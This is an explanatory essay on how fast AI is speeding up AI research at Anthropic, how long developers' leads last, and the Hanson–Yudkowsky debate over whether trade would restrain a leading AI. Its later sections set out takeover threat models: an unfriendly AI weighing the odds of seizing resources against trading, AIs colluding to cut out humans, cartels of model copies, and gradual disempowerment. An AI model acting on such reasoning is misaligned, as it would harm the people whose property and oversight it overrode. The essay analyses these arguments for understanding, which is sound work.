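Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

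After considering all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how progress on those tasks relates to broader usefulness.

The result depends partly on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly released models could fit a steady trend with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. That explanation fails once unreleased models are included. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other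 companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic made a one-time gain then by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning.

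Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's estimates imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. This figure follows from treating the causes as factors that multiply, with AI contributing 2^0.8, or 1.74, and all the other causes together contributing 1.15. The speed-up was larger than many well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

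Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and METR's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Bot Mutiny also notes that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work.

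Anthropic also had its own reason to care whether the figure was above or below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of that document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

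By early November Anthropic was warning investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR's range is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful.

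### What still slows the work down

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might soon change. People were still needed, particularly to check what AI produced and decide what to do next.

Checking became a bottleneck because AI writes code faster than people can read it. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, when Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company called the problem a textbook case of Amdahl's law. AI can also help with checking, and Anthropic says an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers had missed. But a company that lets AI both write and check its code has to accept the errors that the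 AI misses.

Choosing the next step is closer to what people usually mean by research ability. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the next step Claude suggested with the one the researcher had chosen. Claude's suggestion was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. But the comparison covers only single steps within projects that a person had already chosen. Mistakes in choosing a project may take months to discover, so there is much less data on whether AI can choose projects well.

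The shortage of chips for experiments also slows research, and faster coding may worsen it by giving researchers more ideas to test. Companies also have to reorganise their work and agree on priorities. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that technical skill gets too much credit in these discussions, and that competition between companies was probably the biggest cause of progress in 2025. An automated researcher would not necessarily make a badly run laboratory more successful.

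For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected automation to follow roughly the same stages: AI would first make researchers faster, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run the whole research cycle. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

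The sample was small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part and many had published on AI that improves itself. But the participants' account of the early stages has held up well. By September 2026, OpenAI's research intern and the tasks Claude led at Anthropic were clear examples of AI handling parts of a project under human direction. No company had reached the final stage. Participants disagreed most about what would happen after that stage, and we can't yet tell from the 2026 evidence who was right.

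### A better tool or a stronger loop?

Hanson expected AI to help AI research as earlier tools had helped their makers, usefully but without changing the pace much. This described 2025 well, when the best trial found that AI slowed experts down, and it may still have described Google DeepMind in October 2026.

The comparison with Engelbart's team fits Anthropic much less well. If METR's estimate is even roughly right, AI had raised Anthropic's rate of progress by more than half, far more than the gain Hanson saw in Engelbart's team, and the research was improving the same model that sped it up. This is much closer to the loop that Yudkowsky described, although hundreds of people were still part of it.

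Nobody has shown that the acceleration compounds. If AI kept making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, however good the models became, Anthropic would advance at a faster but steady pace, as if it had hired a lot of good researchers. A self-reinforcing loop would require that multiplier to keep rising as each new model took over work that the previous one could not do. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on this condition.

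Some signs suggest that the figure will rise. Claude's share of the work was growing quickly, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Lifland and his colleagues now expect AI in 2027 to be good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than its human ones. But one year of faster progress at one company, partly from causes other than AI, is too little to establish a trend. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss adds little, since nobody has shown that AI caused it.

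By late 2026, AI seems to have become more than an ordinary tool at Anthropic, and a stronger loop had probably begun there. Hanson underestimated how much AI would help its makers while people were still doing a large part of the work. His claim that storms of mutual improvement soon die down remains untested here, because this one has barely started. It has also partly spread beyond Anthropic, which sells its coding tools to others. The Decoder reports that some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use them.

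## How large are developers' leads, and how long do they last?

Faster research at one company can lead to a local takeoff only if its rivals fail to keep up. In his 16 November 2008 post "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed the factors that decide whether the best of several competitors ends up far ahead of the others or only slightly ahead. He used makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor.

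### What lets one competitor pull away

Hanson thought competitors would end up further apart if they had unequal resources, if winning once made it easier to win again, or if quality depended on a few crucial choices, which he called lumpy design. Leaks would keep them closer together by letting the others copy the best. Shared standards would strengthen this effect, since a company can use a leaked idea more easily if its own product works similarly.

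Hanson wrote that with more competitors, the best exceeds the second best by less but exceeds the average by more. If quality follows a bell curve, the better of two competitors is on average 1.13 standard deviations ahead of the other. With ten competitors, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean but only 0.54 ahead of the runner-up.

Hanson thought pioneers' advantage had shrunk over history mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky added that competitors vary more when they have different designs, and that they share less when they have different values or think they are racing for a single prize. Yudkowsky thought AI projects with different values were less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

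### How long rivals took to catch up

One way to measure a developer's lead is to count the months until a rival releases a system that does at least as well on the same test. No single test covers the whole period since 2018, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and researchers move on to harder tests.

The best evidence for the early systems is what developers published about their own models. From late 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a common scale. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, at 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6. In a later dataset, it scored GPT-5 at 150 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. For 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored Claude Fable 5 at 50 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the September version of its Intelligence Index.

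| Leading system | First rival to match it | Delay | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, June 2018) | BERT (Google, October 2018) | 4 months | GLUE, a set of language tests |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs, August 2021) | 14 months | Similar size and similar published results |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (Google, February 2024) | 11 months | Developers' own results on standard tests |
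| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | 3.4 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 3.4 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | about 3 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |

These delays are approximate. Another company may have had an unpublished model as good as GPT-3 before August 2021. OpenAI's lead with o1 would be six and a half months if counted from the preview it released in September 2024. The paired models' uncertainty ranges on Epoch AI's index overlap, so it is safer to say that the rivals caught up than that they moved ahead.

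Even so, leads among the top companies seem to have fallen from about a year to about three months. Faster leaks may be one reason, but more frequent releases also shorten the measured lead, even if nobody learns any faster. A company that releases models rarely may have a model that matches the leader's long before the public sees it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, calculated that the average time between leading releases fell from 213 days in 2022–2024 to 51 days since late 2025.

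Leads have also shrunk less when measured in ability than in time, because the frontier now advances faster. Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At those rates, GPT-4's 11-month lead equalled five or six points, and a 3.4-month lead now equals four.

The size of a lead can depend heavily on the test. On 16 July 2026, about a month after Claude Fable 5 appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a program that users see). Cloutier and colleagues accepted that Kimi K3 might also beat Fable 5 on their own average of four tests for AI agents, which would make Fable 5's lead only a month, but they still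 preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models at cyber tasks.

### Who was ahead in November 2026

Anthropic led the best-known general index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 for the company's November model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. The other scores below are from October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, so they exclude OpenAI's and Google's November releases.

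| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |

Part of a lead on this index comes from spending more on each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. GPT-6.1 Sol scored ten points less than Fable 5.2 but cost $1.27 per task, compared with $26.54 for Fable.

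The index combines nine tests. In October, Anthropic's models led four of them, OpenAI's led two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's led one each. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. No company led at everything, as one would expect if abilities come from many separate improvements.

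### Open models and Chinese models

Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, also called weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps a good deal with the gap between China and the United States.

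Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been 4 months behind closed ones on average since January, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about 3 months. It also found that Chinese models had lagged the frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period was American.

By contrast, the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). According to the survey, the two countries' models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026.

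A percentage difference in score is hard to interpret because its size depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's scale, Stanford's 2.7% gap would be about four points at a score of 150, or three to four months of progress at the recent rate, so the figure is compatible with a real lag. Stanford's claim that the lead changed hands, however, contradicts Epoch AI's data.

Estimates in months depend on the point of comparison, because companies release models in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a lagging model can be compared with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored just above it, was five months old by then, and GPT-5, which scored just below it, was more than eight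 months old. The true lag was probably somewhere in between.

Different tests also give different lags for the same model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared it with earlier closed models on Artificial Analysis' index:

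| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

In April, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

Open models look worse on tests that their developers could not have seen. When CAISI ran a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test that CAISI had written, they scored 42% and 78%. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The best model whose parameters were actually available was 26 points behind. Some of the wider gap may come from the harder science tasks that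 Artificial Analysis added at the same time.

*How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and that poor hosting may lower the scores.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster. They divided recent history into three periods and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. It took about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, eight and a half for o1-preview and just under five for Claude Opus 4.5. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and they also found a lag of six months for GPT-5.2, which they say outperformed Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly between late 2025 and mid-2026. By the time an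 open model matches an old leader, better closed models are available, so open models can match one leader after another and still remain behind.

### How advances spread

For years, developers could learn of rivals' advances most easily from published research. Google published the Transformer, and OpenAI built GPT on it a year later. DeepMind also published its finding that developers should train on more text. A description of a system can be enough to reproduce it, even without the code. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Rivals are also more willing to put effort into something once they know it works.

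Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, so staff moves can weaken a leading developer or strengthen it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, and five years later Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on Artificial Analysis' index. But researchers also move to the richest companies. Epoch AI estimated that junior research scientists earned around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

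Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation. DeepSeek passed on much of the ability of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models by training them on only about 4 billion tokens of its output. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 80%, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Fast Company Middle East reported an allegation that one actor had prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it works.

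Distillation probably explains less of how followers catch up than the developers whose models are distilled suggest. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 at most six weeks after Fable 5, which might be enough time to refine a model but is hardly enough to build one. Epoch AI guessed that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but noted that the follower's model still has to learn by trial and error on real tasks.

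Knowledge may also spread between laboratories through their suppliers. Companies that sell training data work for several laboratories, so they learn what kinds of tasks a leader is paying for and can offer similar ones to others. The leading developers also buy many of the same chips and build on the same basic design, which gives them the shared standards that Hanson had in mind. There is much less direct evidence about this channel than about the others.

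Finally, rivals may have the same idea independently. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on getting better answers by letting models compute for longer, the basis of reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview that September. This parallel research helps to explain why later leads were so short. Epoch AI suggests that a training run typically takes three months, so a company that started copying on the day of a rival's release would need at least that long, plus time to work out what the rival had done. A company that catches up in about three months was probably already working on something similar.

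Secrecy stops leaks, but it doesn't stop other companies from making the same discoveries independently at about the same time. Hanson's argument mostly concerned leaks. If companies with similar staff, chips and methods reach the same ideas within months of one another, a leader would have close competitors even if it shared nothing.

### Few companies can afford the frontier

Ideas spread much more easily than computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI doubted that copying could make up for a tenfold difference, because rich companies can copy poor ones too. Most of a developer's computing goes to experiments, and followers still have to run many of their own. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may really be widening.

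Investment is concentrated as well. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis' index. Being ahead also makes it somewhat easier to stay ahead. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since the general release of its coding tool in May 2025. Anthropic can spend that money on chips, and it can use its best models in its own research before anyone else has access to them.

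But resources do not guarantee a lead. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which was released a month later and scored slightly higher. Moonshot used about a tenth as much as OpenAI to train Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Google and Meta have enormous budgets, yet in October their best overall scores were below those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

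The leading developer has also changed. OpenAI had the strongest model for most of the period from 2020 to 2024, which should have given it the full benefit of cumulative advantage. Google matched it in 2025, and Anthropic was ahead a year later. So far, the benefits of leading have kept most competitors out without keeping any one company ahead.

### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All these comparisons depend on what companies choose to disclose, and companies disclose less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, design and training text, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these. Rivals now have to infer a leader's methods from the finished product, which should slow copying.

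Companies also finish models long before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4. For Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, they assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic had finished training in mid-February 2026, which would make the delay 114 days. These delays change the gap between two companies only if one waits longer than the other. If a company with a three-month public lead holds its models back for four months while its rival releases immediately, the real lead is seven months. Because closed developers all hold models back to some extent, the delay probably distorts comparisons with open developers more than comparisons among closed ones.

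Developers restrict some models because they are dangerous. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, on turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on another cyber test.

Estimates of the gap in cyber ability have ranged widely. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, many people thought Kimi K3 had made that estimate out of date. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber ability, near the low end of Amodei's range.

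A company that kept its best model entirely to itself would block distillation and make copying much harder, but it would give up the revenue from selling that model. No leading company is known to have done this for long with its strongest general system, so there is no good test of how quickly rivals would catch up with one that did.

### Is a lead of months enough?

Hanson expected that the first project to build emulations would be perhaps a year ahead of the next and would earn a great deal, but would not take over. Although the technology turned out to be language models rather than emulations, this describes GPT-3 and GPT-4 fairly well, and leads have since shortened. He was also right that rivals would copy much of what a leader did and that similar designs would make copying easier. But he expected dozens of serious competitors, and only a handful can now pay for the largest training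 runs.

Large single advances in AI design should have favoured Yudkowsky's side of the debate, but they have produced smaller leads than one might expect. Reasoning models were a large step and roughly doubled the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, but a rival matched the first one within about half a year.

A local takeoff also requires much more than the best model. OpenAI was 14 months ahead with GPT-3 and remained a tiny part of the world economy. To outgrow everyone else combined, a leader would have to use its lead to make further progress faster than its rivals could catch up, and no company has done this.

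The record is still weak evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the research, because a lead of the same length puts a developer further ahead when progress is faster. All the leads in the table also arose while companies were publishing or selling their best systems and people were doing much of the work.

In his comments on "Friendliness Factors", Yudkowsky distinguished between a good design, which many competitors can use at once, and a particular computer, which only one can use at a time. The evidence supports this distinction. He imagined an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defended them against other AIs. Leaks would help rivals much less in that case, because rivals could learn everything the leader knew and still lack the computers to run it on.

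## Would trade and mutual dependence restrain a leader?

A developer with a long lead would still need others to supply its chips, electricity and money. Hanson thought this dependence made a takeover difficult and unprofitable. Yudkowsky and Shulman thought a capable enough AI could do without its suppliers, or could gain more by taking what they owned than by trading with them.

### The cost of self-sufficiency

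On 27 November 2008 Hanson posted extracts from "Dreams of Autarky", his 1999 essay on autarky, or self-sufficiency. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and a small tribe could largely look after itself, but people in a modern economy depend on strangers for nearly everything. In the extracts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson argued that futurists keep forgetting this. They imagine space colonies that make everything locally, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants to build one.

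Hanson thought that stories of a local takeoff made the same mistake. They depend on a technology so powerful and so independent of all others that a small group can keep improving it without help from progress elsewhere. He granted that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but argued that groups that trade are too, and that they remain far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own general-purpose chips, even though sending them to distant specialised ones would cost almost nothing. This example is weaker now, since people who use leading AI models send their work to distant data centres full of specialised chips. He also argued that much of the benefit of automation comes at the end, when a factory no longer needs people and can run at full speed. Hanson answered that automated production need not be local, since each group might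 automate one stage and ship its output to the others.

In another post that week, Yudkowsky described what could happen if one group did produce everything it needed itself. In 2008, a laboratory result that promised 50% faster chips had no immediate effect, because somebody had to build a factory to use it. But if emulations running 10,000 times as fast as people could rebuild their own hardware immediately, a group that made the discovery fifty minutes before anyone else would have almost a year of its own time to find more. This works only if the group already controls its whole supply chain, which Hanson thought unlikely.

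### Total war or ordinary business

Hanson's next post, "Total Tech Wars", argued that people can describe any new technology as a war, since some gain more from it than others. If a substantial group believes it is in a total war, it is in one, and everyone else may have to fight. But most conflicts happen within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely spend their gains on hurting the losers. Hanson asked why AI should be different. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that people present a united front and refuse to trade when they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate.

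Hanson explained in "Wrapping Up" why people cooperate even with strangers. They dislike risk, and they have institutions that enforce agreements. They also disagree mostly about who should get resources, and fighting destroys those resources. AI developers could also insure themselves against the harm their systems might do, and exchange shares so that one company's success would enrich the others. Google has done something like this by investing billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. It also supplies Anthropic with chips.

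Yudkowsky had already argued that trade would not restrain a leader in a comment on "Total Tech Wars". An unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would take over the universe, he reasoned, because that gets it 1,000 units of what it wants, while sharing and trading gets it 10. The conclusion follows easily because he assumed that the takeover would succeed. Suppose instead that the numbers are amounts of resources, and that a failed attempt leaves the AI with 1. An AI that cares only about the average outcome should attack if its chance of success is above 0.9%. An AI that values every tenfold gain equally should attack only if its chance is above a third. Hanson's point about risk therefore matters a great deal when the outcome is in doubt, but not when the AI is sure to win.

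How well trade restrains a leader also depends on how steep progress is. Yudkowsky thought that if progress was smooth, no project could dominate, even without sharing. If it was fairly steep, a project that hoarded its discoveries could pull ahead, while sharing would keep projects close together, so projects that expected war could bring it about by hoarding. He expected AI to have cliffs, where one more discovery would let a project take over no matter how much it had shared before. Leads among the top companies are about three months, which suggests that no developer has reached such a cliff yet.

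### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often defend trade with the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can produce 1,000 designs or do 100 repairs in a day, while a person can produce one design or do one repair. Each repair costs the AI ten designs that it could have produced instead, but costs the person only one. If the AI needs one repair a day and pays the person five designs for it, both are better off:

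| | AI ends the day with | Person ends the day with |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 990 designs and 1 repair | 1 design |
| Trade | 995 designs and 1 repair | 5 designs |

Mutually beneficial trade does not guarantee the person a living. The AI will never give more than ten designs for a repair, because it could do the repair itself in the time it takes to make ten designs. If a day's food costs 20 designs, the person can't live on these wages. Improvements to the AI can raise or lower the most it will offer. If it gets better only at designing, it could make more designs in the time each repair takes, so it will offer more. If it instead learns to do 500 repairs a day, it will offer at most two designs for each.

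Now suppose the person owns a plot of land where a data centre could produce 50 designs a day. If the AI rents the plot for 40 designs a day, the person can live comfortably without working. But if seizing the plot would use up less than 35 designs a day, the AI does better by seizing it, even if it loses the five designs a day it gained from trading for repairs.

The principle assumes that this last case does not occur. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that each side must own itself and be free to refuse the trade. In David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine, and either could go back to making both. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for each country to do what it did best, but the Portuguese might get nothing for their work. Horses could not refuse to work either. One commenter put the American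 horse population at about 20 million in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959.

### Wages under full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what happens to wages when computers can do all economically valuable work. His result resembles the limit on what the AI would pay for repairs. A worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. The economy grows with computing power but this ceiling does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

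Restrepo also found that total wages would be higher than before automation if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the market must pay them at least that much. Like Ricardo's principle, this argument assumes that people can choose to be left alone. It can also fail if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

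The shift could take years. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has, the computers would catch up in roughly 9 to 13 years. The shift would come sooner if an AI could do a person's job with less computing power than a brain uses.

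Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how scarce land could push wages down. In a standard model, output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c. Take 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as illustrative exponents. If AI multiplies the number of workers by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology makes up the loss.

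Barnett expects technology to improve fast enough to support wages for many years, but not after it approaches physical limits. He guesses a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The model does not produce these figures, and the timing depends on how soon land and energy become a serious constraint.

Some work might continue to need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers essential physical tasks that take a great deal of computing power to automate. If the economy can never have enough computing power to replace everyone who does such a task, some of them will keep their jobs. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), fewer tasks need people as full automation approaches, but AI can make people more productive at the tasks that remain. A leader that still needed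 people to repair power lines would have a reason to keep them alive and willing to work, but this protection would weaken as robots improved.

People can also live on income other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, partly through their investments. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour, so they have an interest in this forecast. The forecast depends on AIs, or the people who control them, continuing to respect what everyone else owns.

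In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that this would last. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. At first people might grow richer while losing influence. Later, AIs might outbid them for land and energy until even necessities became unaffordable. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover or any developer leading the rest.

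*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is reasonable because a social crisis could disrupt the investment and supply chains that AI needs. But it is a reason to expect delay or disorder, and doesn't explain how people would keep their influence once the economy could run without them.

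### Cartels of copies

Trade restrains a leader less if the leader can find all the help it needs inside its own organisation. Shulman argued that emulations would make this possible. Once running a copy of an engineer cost less than an engineer's salary, it would be cheaper for a project to copy its own engineers than to hire outsiders or work with competitors. If it had scanned a few capable people who shared an ideology, it could have millions of workers who began with identical aims. Shulman thought this would create cartels with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

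Hanson doubted that such a cartel would hold together, since even twins fight and ideological movements split. He also thought a project that wanted profits would choose people for their sanity and earning power instead of extreme loyalty. Shulman answered that owners could test the copies' loyalty exhaustively and regularly restore them from saved versions before their values drifted. He also argued that humans could live on their investments in emulations only if the emulations were obedient, but that a government with enough obedient emulations could use them to take over the world.

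Language models fit Shulman's description better than emulations do. Copies of a model have the same parameters, and a developer can run huge numbers of them and reset them at will, without finding loyal volunteers. But rival firms use the same model, so copies that follow their customers' instructions compete with one another. A cartel would form only if a developer put enough copies to work for itself, or if the copies put goals of their own ahead of their instructions. A cartel under a company's control seems easier to arrange, because developers already use many copies for their own research.

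### Would AIs protect human property?

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had overlooked a problem that arises even without a cartel. It is much easier to argue that no AI will outrun the others than that AIs as a group will not outrun humans. The AIs might share every improvement, advance together, and then agree to cut out the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans". Yudkowsky thought they would find this agreement trivial to reach and hugely profitable.

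Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to put these at risk. He thought exterminating humans while preserving those institutions would be far from easy. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need neighbours who will respect their savings. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* adds that machines that had gained power gradually and lawfully would have no more reason to kill humans than people now have to kill retirees. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommended that humans and machines live intermingled, so that natural alliances would include both.

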